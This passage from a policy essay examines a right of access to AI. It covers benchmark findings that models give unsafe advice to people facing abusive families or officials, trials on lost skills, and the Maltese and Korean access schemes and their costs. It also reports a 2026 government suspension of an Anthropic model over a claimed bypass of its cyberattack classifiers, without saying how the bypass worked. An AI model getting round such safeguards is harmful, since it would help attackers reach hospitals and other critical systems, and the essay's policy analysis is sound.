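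Models repeatedly made the mistake of assuming that police, courts and employers would treat people fairly. When a woman in a Middle Eastern country wrote that she was under pressure to marry the man who had raped her, models suggested calling the police. When a Pakistani child held in debt bondage at a brick kiln asked for help, models advised talking openly with his father and practising mindfulness.

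No model scored above 3.08 out of 5 for safety, and models usually scored lowest on social harm, meaning punishment by the person's family, employer or community. The strongest models also wrote the most fitting and sympathetic replies. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.76 for tone, and across the 15 models the gap between tone and safety scores grew almost in step with overall quality. Iranmanesh and colleagues call this "paper empathy". It is dangerous in practice because a frightened person is more likely to follow advice from someone who seems to understand.

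The benchmark probably makes the models look better than they would in practice, because all the messages are in English. A child at a Pakistani brick kiln is unlikely to write in English, and the UN panel notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little text to train on. The benchmark probably makes the models look worse in another respect, because each model gets only one message. A real person could reply that the police are on her father's side, and the model could then change its advice.

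The scoring is reasonably trustworthy for an automated method. On a sample of answers, the AI judge agreed closely with people from the regions concerned, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Residents of 37 countries checked 200 of the scenarios and correctly recognised the situation in 94.5 percent of them. A bigger limitation is that nobody scored human advisers on the same messages. A local women's organisation would probably do better than any of these models, but many of these people would otherwise turn to someone like a worried cousin, who might not.

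It also matters which model a person can get. GPT-OSS-20B is small enough to run on a good laptop, so a person in danger could use it without depending on any provider, but its advice scored close to the bottom of the scale in the table.

### Whether relying on AI weakens skill

Even good help can leave people less able to do things for themselves, and the best evidence comes from schools. In 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary pupils in Türkiye. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. Another used a version, set up with teachers' help, that gave hints and led pupils through the steps instead of giving them the answer. Compared with pupils who had no AI, the first group solved 48 percent more problems in practice and the second 127 percent more.

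The researchers then set an exam without AI. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had one. Those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as pupils without AI, so the safeguards removed most of the harm, but the large gains in practice led to no visible improvement in what pupils knew. Both versions ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their instructions. The panel reports that 31 percent of secondary pupils surveyed in Europe already use AI to generate complete solutions, which is much closer to using the ordinary chatbot than the tutoring version.

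Adults also seem to risk learning less when they use AI to do something new. In a trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a later quiz about the library, against 67 percent for those without, and they were not significantly faster at the tasks. Developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did considerably better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

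People may also lose skills they already have. A study of four Polish clinics examined colonoscopies that doctors did without AI, before and after they began routinely using it to help spot precancerous growths. The share of patients in whom they found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

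Losing a skill may not be worth preventing if people have secure access to a tool that replaces it. Hardly anyone minds being unable to extract square roots by hand, and a developer who always has AI may not need to know a programming library. But a pupil who cannot do algebra without a chatbot is in trouble when her free allowance runs out in the middle of her homework, and she can't take the chatbot into the exam. Access can therefore create the need that is supposed to justify it. That need strengthens her claim not to lose the service suddenly, but it is an odd reason for having given it to her in the first place.

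Schools therefore have good reason to provide AI differently from how a general public service would. Pupils have a right to an education, and the Turkish trial suggests that a plain chatbot account can work against it. The panel reports that about a third of teachers used AI in 2024 and that only around 40 percent had received training in it, so most schools were not equipped to choose the better version.

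### What better models change

Models are improving so fast that some of this evidence is out of date. On HearsayBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 2.75 on whether people could act on its advice, and its successor GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.17. The Oxford participants did badly partly because they left out information. A model that can infer from an Afghan girl's message that the law bars her from school is much more likely to notice that a patient hasn't mentioned how the headache began, and to ask. The newest models would probably have helped those participants much more than GPT-4o did. Each such improvement weakens the case that everyone needs a trained helper as well as access to a strong model.

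Safety has improved less. Between the same two models, the score for avoiding physical harm rose from 2.73 to 3.48, while the score for avoiding social harm rose only from 2.45 to 2.68. Within the Claude family, usable advice improved a lot but safety did not improve. For people who live under a hostile government or with a violent family, a right to help from a person who knows the place still seems better than a right to AI.

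Better models are also unlikely to fix the loss of skill and may worsen it, because people have less reason to work through problems when the answers are more reliable. In Türkiye the harm depended on the chatbot's instructions, and a stronger model with the same instructions would still have given away the answers. The Kenyan result is harder to predict. A stronger model might warn a shopkeeper that she cannot afford a price cut, if she tells it enough about her accounts.

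Trials take so long that their results rarely apply to the models people are using. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and Nature Medicine published the trial in February 2026, the month OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The UN panel calls this an evidence dilemma, in which evidence may arrive too late to use. A government that wanted to guarantee access could avoid part of this problem by testing the guarantee as it introduced it. It might choose at random which districts received accounts first and which also received an adviser at the library, then compare evictions, school results and missed hospital appointments a year later.

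## What a guarantee would contain, who would owe it and what it would cost

Some governments are going ahead without waiting for trials like these. Malta has been giving out paid AI subscriptions since May 2026, and South Korea plans to open a free service to its whole population on 15 December. Anyone who wants to write a right to AI into law can learn from both schemes, partly from what their terms leave out.

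### What Malta and South Korea promise

The Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026) describes the Maltese scheme, which offers citizens and residents aged 14 or over a free online course of about two hours, in Maltese or English. Those who finish get a year of either ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, or Microsoft 365 Personal, which includes the chatbot Copilot.

The terms give participants less than the announcement suggests. In *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which runs the scheme, says it can revoke the licence and has no obligation to renew or fund it after 12 months. People who finish the course therefore have only a weak claim to the subscription.

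After seven weeks, more than 29,000 people had started the programme and 15,839 had finished its three courses, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished. Malta has 574,250 residents (Quartz, 2026), so fewer than 6 percent of them had earned a subscription worth $240 at list price.

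The November figures come from Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*, which reports that the government will not publish its agreement with OpenAI. Economy minister Silvio Schembri said the agreement contains commercially sensitive information but offered to show it to an opposition member of parliament in confidence. The public does not know what the first year costs or who will pay for a second. According to Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription*, the state could pay again, or residents could pay or go back to the free version.

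South Korea's promise is broader. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief policy aide, said in July that the country should treat AI as a basic right, not a luxury (Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, will each run a service, mostly on Korean models.

Officials explained the terms to bidders that month (안, 2026, *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스*). The essential functions of the chatbot, and of an agent that finds and applies for public services, must be free and without usage limits. Companies may charge for specialised or advanced functions or fund them with advertising. They hold the users' data and are responsible for leaks and mistakes.

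The Korean government's reasons for the scheme resemble the worry about dependence. Koh (2026), in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, mentions the tight limits on free versions of foreign chatbots and the risk that their makers will raise prices or withdraw. The scheme has no take-up figures yet, because companies were still making final checks when The Korea Herald published *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026).

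Other offers are narrower. Estonia gave nearly 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades free ChatGPT as a national experiment (PCW Plus, *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*). Malaysia has promised subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 (The Star, *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM*, 2026). In India, OpenAI is offering academic researchers at selected institutions a free year of ChatGPT Plus, though as a promotion rather than a public guarantee (Mathrubhumi, 2026).

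Two larger schemes never happened. Newspapers reported in May 2025 that the United Arab Emirates would give every resident ChatGPT Plus, but OpenAI had promised only to enable ChatGPT nationwide. In Britain, the Guardian reported that August that Sam Altman and the technology secretary had discussed giving the whole population ChatGPT Plus, at a cost of up to £2 billion, but the idea went no further.

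### Four possible minimums

A free chatbot is the cheapest thing a state could guarantee. Most people with an internet connection can already use one, so the guarantee would add little access. It would make that access more secure, because a law could require companies to give notice before cutting their free services and oblige the state to step in if they all cut them. Maria would be no better off, since her assistant would still stop after five exchanges.

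A paid-tier service, like the one Malta provides, usually has better models and higher limits. When it announced the Maltese deal, OpenAI (2026) compared intelligence to electricity and said people should be able "to use as much as they need". But its $20 plan, ChatGPT Plus, limits use. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, the British journalist O'Malley (2026) describes paying for Plus and still reaching the limit, after which it stops answering for hours or even days. The next plan costs $100 a month for five times as much use. O'Malley builds software with ChatGPT and uses far more than most people. Still, a law that guaranteed "the paid version" would let the company decide what the right contains.

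Frazier's proposal guarantees a monthly amount of AI use instead of a particular product. Congress would create an AI Access Fund, the Treasury would negotiate bulk prices with certified providers, and each American could spend a monthly allocation of tokens with any of them. Frazier does not say how large the allocation would be. Counting it in tokens is awkward, because a token from a large model can cost many times as much as one from a small model. An allowance in dollars would let Maria translate her menus on a cheap model and keep most of the money for her eviction case.

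She would also need to be able to save her unused allowance. People tend to need legal or medical help in bursts, so an allowance that expired every month might go mostly unused for two years and then run out the week before her hearing.

Altman's universal basic compute, which he floated on a podcast in 2024, would give each person a share of the computing behind a future model, GPT-7, to use, sell or donate, say to cancer research. Malta, by contrast, forbids people to sell or give away their subscriptions. If they could sell, someone who was behind on the rent probably would, leaving her with money but no AI. On the capabilities view that may be a good result, since the money might do more for her. But then the government might as well give her money in the first place.

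The most ambitious minimum is parity with the frontier, meaning that everyone gets the best model on sale. People would still be unequal, because some could use the model more than others. If Maria has an hour with it and her landlord's law firm can run it for a thousand hours on the same case, the firm keeps its advantage. A government could prevent that only by limiting how much time the firm may buy.

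### A fixed minimum or a rising one

Whether the guaranteed minimum should rise over time depends on what people use it for. A blind man whose app reads his post correctly loses nothing when other people get a better app. The state could define his minimum by the task, such as reading a printed letter without serious mistakes, and keep it at that level. But a job applicant's letter competes with letters that better models have polished, so a service that never changed would become less useful to her every year.

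The simplest way to make the minimum rise is to fix a sum of money. The price of a given quality of answer has fallen quickly, so the same sum would buy a better service each year, although it could still fall further behind the best. Another way is to tie the minimum to what others have, as the European Union does when it sets its poverty line at 60 percent of median income.

South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, used a loose version of that second standard when he said that the free service had reached 90 percent of the performance of paid foreign AI (송, 2026, *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*). That figure is hard to interpret, because a model that scores 90 percent as well on easy questions may fail at most of the hard ones. A limit on the time lag would be easier to check. For example, the law could require the guaranteed model to be no more than a year behind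 the best one on sale. Open-weight models now trail by months, so a state could meet that rule without the agreement of any frontier company.

Even a year's lag can matter in a lawsuit. It seems better to provide extra access case by case than to give everybody the strongest service all year. A court could grant a larger allowance to a tenant without a lawyer when her landlord files for eviction, much as it might assign her an interpreter. This would tie the higher level to her existing right to a fair hearing. Competition between businesses would not qualify, because no business has a right to win it.

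### What it would cost

The yearly cost is the number of people covered, times the share who use the service, times the yearly price. At $20 a month, a country of 10 million people would pay $2.4 billion if everyone took part and $1.2 billion if half did. On O'Malley's $100 plan, it would pay $12 billion if everyone took part.

A government would not pay the list price. The £2 billion that the Guardian mentioned is about £29 a year per person in Britain, roughly an eighth of what a subscriber paid. At that price, covering 10 million people would cost around $400 million a year. The £2 billion was only an upper limit for a deal that nobody signed, but it is one of the few public indications of bulk prices, since the price Malta agreed is secret.

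South Korea pays for computing instead of subscriptions. Its 2027 budget is 250 billion won, according to 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까…정부 "공동 브랜드·접점 검토"*. About 170 billion of this rents some 2,000 Nvidia B200 AI processors, 30 billion goes directly to the three operators, and 50 billion goes to developing AI agents. The total comes to about 4,900 won per resident, or $3.40 at 1,450 won to the dollar. Each operator hopes for 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026. If they all succeed, and nobody uses two services, the budget is about $11.50 per user.

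This is only the state's share of the cost, because the operators also invest their own money, some of which they may earn back from advertising and extra features. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, estimates how many people the chips could serve. Nam starts from Nvidia's figure that one B200 can produce about 10,000 tokens a second with Llama 3.3, a medium-sized open-weight model, and assumes that each user asks four questions a day, that an answer takes 500 tokens, and that demand at the busiest time is six times the average. On those assumptions, 256 chips could serve 18.4 million people a day.

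Under the same assumptions, 2,000 chips would produce about 105 trillion tokens a year, so the rent comes to roughly $1.10 per million tokens. Four short answers a day would then cost about 80 cents per person per year, not counting staff and support.

Nam warns that the real number of users could be much lower. SK Telecom has built a model about seven times the size of Llama 3.3, and a larger model needs more computing for each token. Models that reason at length before answering also use many more tokens. Suppose each answer takes 5,000 tokens and costs $10 per million, which is what OpenAI charged developers for GPT-5's output when it launched in August 2025. Four answers a day would then cost $73 a year. These are the results for 10 million people:

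| What the state pays for | Per person covered, per year | 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Four short answers a day, medium-sized model | $0.80 | $8 million |
| South Korea's 2027 budget, spread over all residents | $3.40 | $34 million |
| Four long, reasoned answers a day at $10 per million tokens | $73 | $730 million |
| $20 subscription, half the people take it | $120 | $1.2 billion |
| $20 subscription, everyone takes it | $240 | $2.4 billion |
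| $100 subscription, everyone takes it | $1,200 | $12 billion |

American public libraries cost about $40 to $50 per resident a year to run, or $400 million to $500 million for 10 million people. A $20 monthly subscription for everyone would cost about five times as much as the libraries. A basic chatbot would cost less than a tenth as much. The objection that a right to AI is unaffordable is therefore strong if the right guarantees a paid tier and the country pays close to the list price, but weak if it guarantees only a basic service.

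### Whether there is enough computing and electricity

Crowcroft and colleagues expect demand to exceed supply however much governments are willing to pay. Their estimate starts with 7 billion phone subscriptions. Of these, 70 percent are smartphones, and 30 percent of those smartphones use AI, which gives 1.47 billion users. They then assume that each user's apps send 60 AI requests a second at peak, or 88 billion requests a second worldwide.

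The total depends mostly on the assumption that each user's apps send 60 requests a second. If they sent one request a minute instead, the total would fall by a factor of 3,600. By comparison, if all smartphones used AI instead of 30 percent of them, it would rise a little more than threefold. Crowcroft and colleagues offer the 60 as part of a thought experiment and support it only with an analogy to digital maps, which many apps now use in the background. They also calculate the total as if all 1.47 billion people reached their peak use in the same second.

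Under Nam's assumptions, the same 1.47 billion people would ask four questions a day, and demand would peak at about 408,000 requests a second, some 216,000 times fewer than in the previous estimate. Around 20,000 B200 chips, ten times the number South Korea plans to rent, could answer them with a medium-sized model. Each chip draws about a kilowatt. Doubling that to cover cooling and other equipment gives a total of 40 megawatts, which one data centre could supply.

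The paper's energy figure also looks too high for ordinary use. It cites an estimate that an AI search may use up to a thousand times the energy of a conventional one. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text question to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, close to the 0.3 watt-hours it once published for a web search. At that rate, four questions a day for 10 million people would use about 3.5 gigawatt-hours a year, as much electricity as a thousand European homes use.

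The worry makes more sense for agents, which can work for hours on one request. Nam notes that an unlimited free service might attract the heavy workloads of people who now pay, and that the plan to turn the chatbot into an agent could raise costs further. President Lee Jae Myung has proposed a "data dividend" that would reward people for using the service more, because their use improves it. The reward would also encourage use that adds to the state's computing bill. Help Net Security describes a way to store and reuse pieces of earlier work that might cut computing for common tasks tenfold, but this would not make unlimited use cheap.

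A promise of unlimited use is therefore risky. When chips run short, a few heavy users could slow the service for a pensioner with one question about her benefits. A state would do better to promise a modest amount that it can deliver even at the busiest hour, and to treat anything beyond that as a bonus.

### Who would owe what

The right holder's own state is the obvious first choice to owe the guarantee, because it can raise taxes, its residents can sue it, and it can choose whether to provide an AI service or a human adviser. Under the minimum core model, it would owe everyone a basic service immediately, in the languages they speak, and would add larger allowances as money permitted. It would also owe some people a way to use the service without a smartphone. SK Telecom plans to let Koreans reach its service by phone call or text message, which seems to meet that need better than a subscription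 would.

It is hard to justify giving companies a duty to serve everyone free, because each can ask why the duty falls on it and not on a competitor. A levy avoids this problem because each company would owe a known share. Frazier gives two ways of funding his allowance, and one is a levy on the revenue of frontier companies above a certain size. The companies would probably pass some of it on to paying customers, as American phone companies do with their contributions to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises connections for rural areas, schools and people on low incomes.

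Frazier's other option is to redirect money from that fund, but the fund is far too small. It spends a little over $8 billion a year, or about $2 a month for each American, while a $20-a-month subscription for all of them would cost about $82 billion a year. Redirecting the money would also reduce funding for the internet connections people need to use AI.

A state that buys AI services could reasonably require the seller, by contract, to follow rules on retiring models, closing accounts and switching providers. South Korea's operators already accept liability for data and errors. Guaranteeing people an AI agent would also require other businesses to cooperate. *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (Nam, 2026) reports that some service providers have restricted AI agents because of doubts about identity checks, personal data and responsibility for mistakes.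 An agent that banks and railways refuse to deal with is not much use, though a government can at least order its own offices to accept it.

Poorer countries could not meet even the first of these duties alone. In Malawi, where economic output is roughly $500 to $600 per person a year, a $240 subscription would take more than a third of that. South Korea's $3.40 is closer to what such a country could pay, but a chatbot would reach few Malawians until more of them had electricity and phones. Richer states have a general duty under the covenant on economic and social rights to give international assistance, which would be better spent on connections and on models that work in Chichewa than on foreign subscriptions.

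That duty still does not specify which state owes the teacher in Malawi what. Governments solved a similar problem for vaccines with Gavi, a fund that buys in bulk for poor countries with money from rich ones and asks each recipient to pay a larger share as its income grows. A fund for AI could work the same way, but until one exists, she can press a claim only against her own government.

A law of this kind would answer most of O'Neill's objection for people in states that can afford it. It would specify who holds the right (for example, residents aged 14 or over), what service they get, which ministry owes it and which court hears complaints. It would not give the right a moral basis, because governments can pass such laws for other reasons. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026) describes the Korean plan as an industrial bet, and the rule that at least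 half of the AI must be Korean helps Korean companies more than it helps Korean tenants. A right based only on industrial policy would be easy to repeal once the industry no longer needed it.

Neither country has yet created an enforceable right. Malta's authority can revoke a licence, and officials in Seoul suggested that if a service was poor, the ministry might choose another company after an annual review. This could improve the service in the long run, but it would not help someone whose account closed the day before a deadline for benefits. She would need an office that had to answer her, and the power to take it to court if it did not.

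## Safety restrictions and a right of access

If a person whose account was closed takes the state to court, the government may reply that officials acted for safety reasons, and sometimes this will be true. A model that can find weak points in a hospital's software is useful to the hospital's engineers, but also to criminals who want to hold the hospital to ransom. No sensible legislature would create a right of access without exceptions, but the right would protect people very little if officials could override it just by mentioning danger.

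### The proportionality test

Human rights lawyers handle this problem with a test called proportionality. The United Nations committee that monitors the covenant on economic and social rights applied it to science and technology in General Comment No. 25. A limit on the right to benefit from them has to meet these conditions:

- A law must provide for the limit. The Limburg Principles, a guide to the covenant that a group of experts wrote in 1986, add that the law must be general and already in force.
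- The limit must promote "the general welfare in a democratic society".
- It must leave people the minimum core of the right.
- If several measures could reasonably achieve the aim, the government must choose the one that restricts people's rights least.
- The burden on people must not outweigh the benefit.

Aswad's argument that people have a right to receive AI output relies on the other 1966 covenant, the one on civil and political rights. Its test for restrictions is similar, but it expressly allows limits for national security, which the drafters of the economic covenant left out. This difference may not matter much, because a government that restricted AI to prevent cyberattacks would argue that safe hospitals and power stations are part of the general welfare, and most judges would probably agree.

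A government can limit a right in this way without abolishing it, as freedom of movement shows. A health officer may confine a man with infectious tuberculosis, because public health is a permitted reason. But under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27*, reproduced by the Carter Center, she must use "the least intrusive instrument" that might work. If he can safely stay at home, she may not lock him in a hospital, and she may not confine him once he is no longer infectious. If she confined a healthy journalist, a judge would order the journalist's release. Without the right, the officer would not have to justify confining either of them.

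Courts often defer to ministers on national security, however, and the right has no force if judges accept every claim of danger without asking for evidence.

The test also binds only governments, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. When a company restricts a model on its own initiative, judges could apply the test only if a statute required them to, as a law guaranteeing a public AI service might.

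### Refusing some kinds of help

The mildest restriction is to have a model refuse particular requests. Someone who cannot get instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen still has the rest of the service, and no accepted right depends on those instructions. If the model refused only such requests, the restriction would easily pass the test.

In practice, safety restrictions also block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the restrictions on Claude Fable 5, a model the company released on 9 June 2026. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, monitor each exchange and block requests that appear to ask for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, because a wider safety margin lets fewer dangerous ones through. The margin for Fable 5 was much wider than for any earlier model. At the end of June the company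 added a stricter classifier, which it acknowledged would interrupt more ordinary programming work.

Whether such a wide margin is proportionate depends on what blocked users get instead. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is a small loss for a programmer fixing a shopping website, but a bigger one for a rural clinic's only computer technician, who wants to find the flaws in her own network before someone else does. Anthropic's classifiers block requests to find flaws because attackers make the same requests.

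These safeguards also reduce people's privacy. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. Maria might hesitate to tell the model everything about her eviction case if she knew this. A judge would have to consider that loss of privacy along with the blocked requests.

### Vetted access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Only a small number of organisations could use Mythos 5, all partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. This is vetted access, in which a provider or government gives a powerful tool only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Many countries treat explosives the same way, allowing quarries but not the general public to buy them.

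Vetted access restricts people less than keeping a model from everyone, and it gives defenders a chance to repair their systems before attackers can use the model. How long a government could justify it depends on how far the model is ahead of others. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) advises readers to assume that other leading models are no more than a few months behind. If so, restricting one model for a few months may give defenders time to fix the worst flaws in important software, but a government could not justify restricting it for years, since by then attackers would have something as good.

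A harder problem is who does the vetting. S&P Global (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily show new models to the US government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Large companies and government agencies are obvious candidates, while a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software used by thousands of hospitals is easier to overlook, although he may need the model more. A government that took a right of access seriously would publish the criteria, let anyone apply and explain its rejections.

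### Excluding minors and foreigners

Age limits are easier to defend than most exclusions because everyone is young once and outgrows them. Narrow limits are easier to defend than broad ones. In November 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations, after families had sued the company over teenagers' suicides. A law requiring that restriction would take away little that teenagers have a right to.

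A ban on all AI for people under 18 would be much harder to justify. It would keep them from tools that could help with their education, and the trial in Türkiye suggests a less restrictive measure, which is to give pupils a tutoring version instead of an ordinary chatbot. Any age limit also burdens adults, who may have to show identification before asking a question about their health.

Nationality is a worse criterion, because the duty to end discrimination applies immediately and the committee lists national origin among the prohibited grounds. It is also a poor guide to danger, since a rule against foreigners would exclude a Kenyan nurse but not an American extortionist. An order against particular foreign intelligence services would be far easier to defend, because it would target users for what they are likely to do.

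### The June 2026 suspension

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government restricted access to them by nationality. In a letter the company received on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials cited national security but gave no specific details. The company believed they were worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

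Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. Hundreds of millions of people had been able to use Fable 5. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, many foreign governments, including close US allies, were already relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Anthropic's older models kept working.

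The company obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. It said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could find without any bypass. It also argued that no safeguard in the industry is perfect, so applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both Anthropic's account and a very different one from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had demonstrated a serious bypass, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

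The government never published evidence for its view, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in its own. Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic. The company found in tests that several weaker models could do what had alarmed the officials. It also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic strengthened the safeguards in response to the complaint, so the complaint had some substance.

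On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users around the world the next day, nearly three weeks after turning it off.

The order would have had trouble meeting the requirement that limits be provided for by law. Commerce used a procedure for telling a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence to export something. But it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never receives the model itself, and that the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners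 from every country.

Rozenshtein was more generous and found the legal framework plausible on its face, but he still called the order "a standardless export letter". Even if American judges had upheld the order, nobody could have known the rule in advance, because the letter was confidential.

The order also does poorly on the test of necessity. The dispute ended when Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour that worried officials, which left the rest of Fable 5 available. If there was time to wait for the classifier, it was the less restrictive measure. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka observes that the order would have affected far fewer people if Anthropic had collected its users' nationalities. That is true, but everyone would then have had to disclose their nationality to use a chatbot, and the order would still have shut out the Kenyan nurse.

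Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department assesses such risks. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* raises the question of who may turn off such a model, and on what evidence.

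The best defence of the officials is that they had to act quickly. If they believed that attackers were about to misuse the model, they could not hold a public hearing first. A proportionality test can let a government suspend a model at once and justify the decision soon afterwards. It is much harder to excuse the officials' failure to say, over the following days, what the danger was and what Anthropic had to do to end the suspension.

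The suspension would have made little difference to a guaranteed service, though. Someone whose service ran on one of Anthropic's older models would have noticed nothing. Officials restricted the liberty to use two of the strongest models, and a person can lose that liberty and still have everything that a modest right to be supplied with AI would give her.

### The duty to protect life

Governments can also violate rights by restricting AI too little. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019) calls life "the supreme right", and states have to protect people's lives as well as refrain from taking them. Druzin and colleagues argue that this duty already obliges states to regulate AI because AI could destroy humanity.

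They base the argument on cases about other dangers. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, so the duty covers hazardous activities even before anyone has died. The danger need not be immediate. When Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia was failing to protect them from climate change, the Human Rights Committee considered the harm the sea might cause 10 to 15 years later.

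This argument applies even if the danger is uncertain, because it relies on the precautionary principle. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious and irreversible harm. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must set up a legal framework for AI, including licensing and supervision, even though experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

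The weakest step is extending the precautionary approach to AI. The Human Rights Committee endorsed that approach expressly for environmental damage, and the European Court has required a "real and immediate risk" in complaints that police failed to protect a particular person. In the Australian case the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because the state still had time to act. Druzin and colleagues reply that a right to life that protected people only from imminent and proven dangers would be useless against the largest dangers, and that courts are supposed to interpret the right so that it works in practice.

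Other critics argue that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks are speculative, so regulation would do more harm than good. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety when a harm could be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. But he also wants governments to choose the cheapest measures that work, which resembles the rule that they must choose the least restrictive means.

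Even if the argument succeeds, it does not oblige states to take AI away from people. Courts let states choose how to protect life, and licensing or safety testing may be enough. The duty to protect life can also favour access, since a model that finds a tumour or a flaw in a hospital's software may save lives. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has urged states to use AI for health and to protect the right to life. An official who defends a restriction by citing that right therefore has to show that the restriction would probably prevent more deaths than it caused.

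### Whether the right would bar a pause

Some people want to stop the development of stronger AI, at least for a time. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to the trade publication Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

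A right of access would not in itself prevent a pause on new models. It would not entitle anyone to a model that does not exist, and people could keep using the services they already have. Montana's right-to-compute law would not stop Congress from imposing a pause either, because federal law overrides conflicting state law.

The right to science is a more serious obstacle to a pause on AI. The committee wrote that states must make sure that scientific progress "is actually taking place", and that limits on the content of research carry "a strict burden of justification". A pause could also delay medicines and other inventions that would save lives. But scientists themselves have accepted pauses. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety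 rules under which most of the work could resume. That pause was narrow and ended when there were rules to replace it, and a pause on AI would be easier to justify if it had the same limits.

A pause would also have to reduce the danger. If American companies stopped and foreign ones did not, the danger might arrive a little later from somewhere else, while the delay still harmed people. This is a reason to prefer a pause that several countries join. Anthropic has itself called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes its proposal as one for the industry to slow down collectively.

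The right would matter more if a ban covered models already in use. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the Sanders bill would criminalise today's AI. If so, the law would take away services that people rely on, and the committee allows such backward steps only in exceptional circumstances. Congress could avoid most of this problem by exempting existing models or giving people time to move to permitted ones.

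In other respects, both the bill and the lawsuit compare well with the June letter. With the bill, Congress would debate a public law that applied to every company. In the lawsuit, the companies can answer the nonprofits' evidence and appeal if they lose. But a court order against five companies would leave their rivals free to continue, which is a good reason to prefer legislation.

### Whether the guarantee can leave out the strongest models

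An easy way to reconcile safety with a right of access is to say, as Lehane does, that the guaranteed minimum never included frontier models. This works for Maria's ordinary needs, because a model can explain an eviction notice or read a letter aloud without being able to break into computer networks. The government could therefore restrict models that have that ability without reducing what she is guaranteed.

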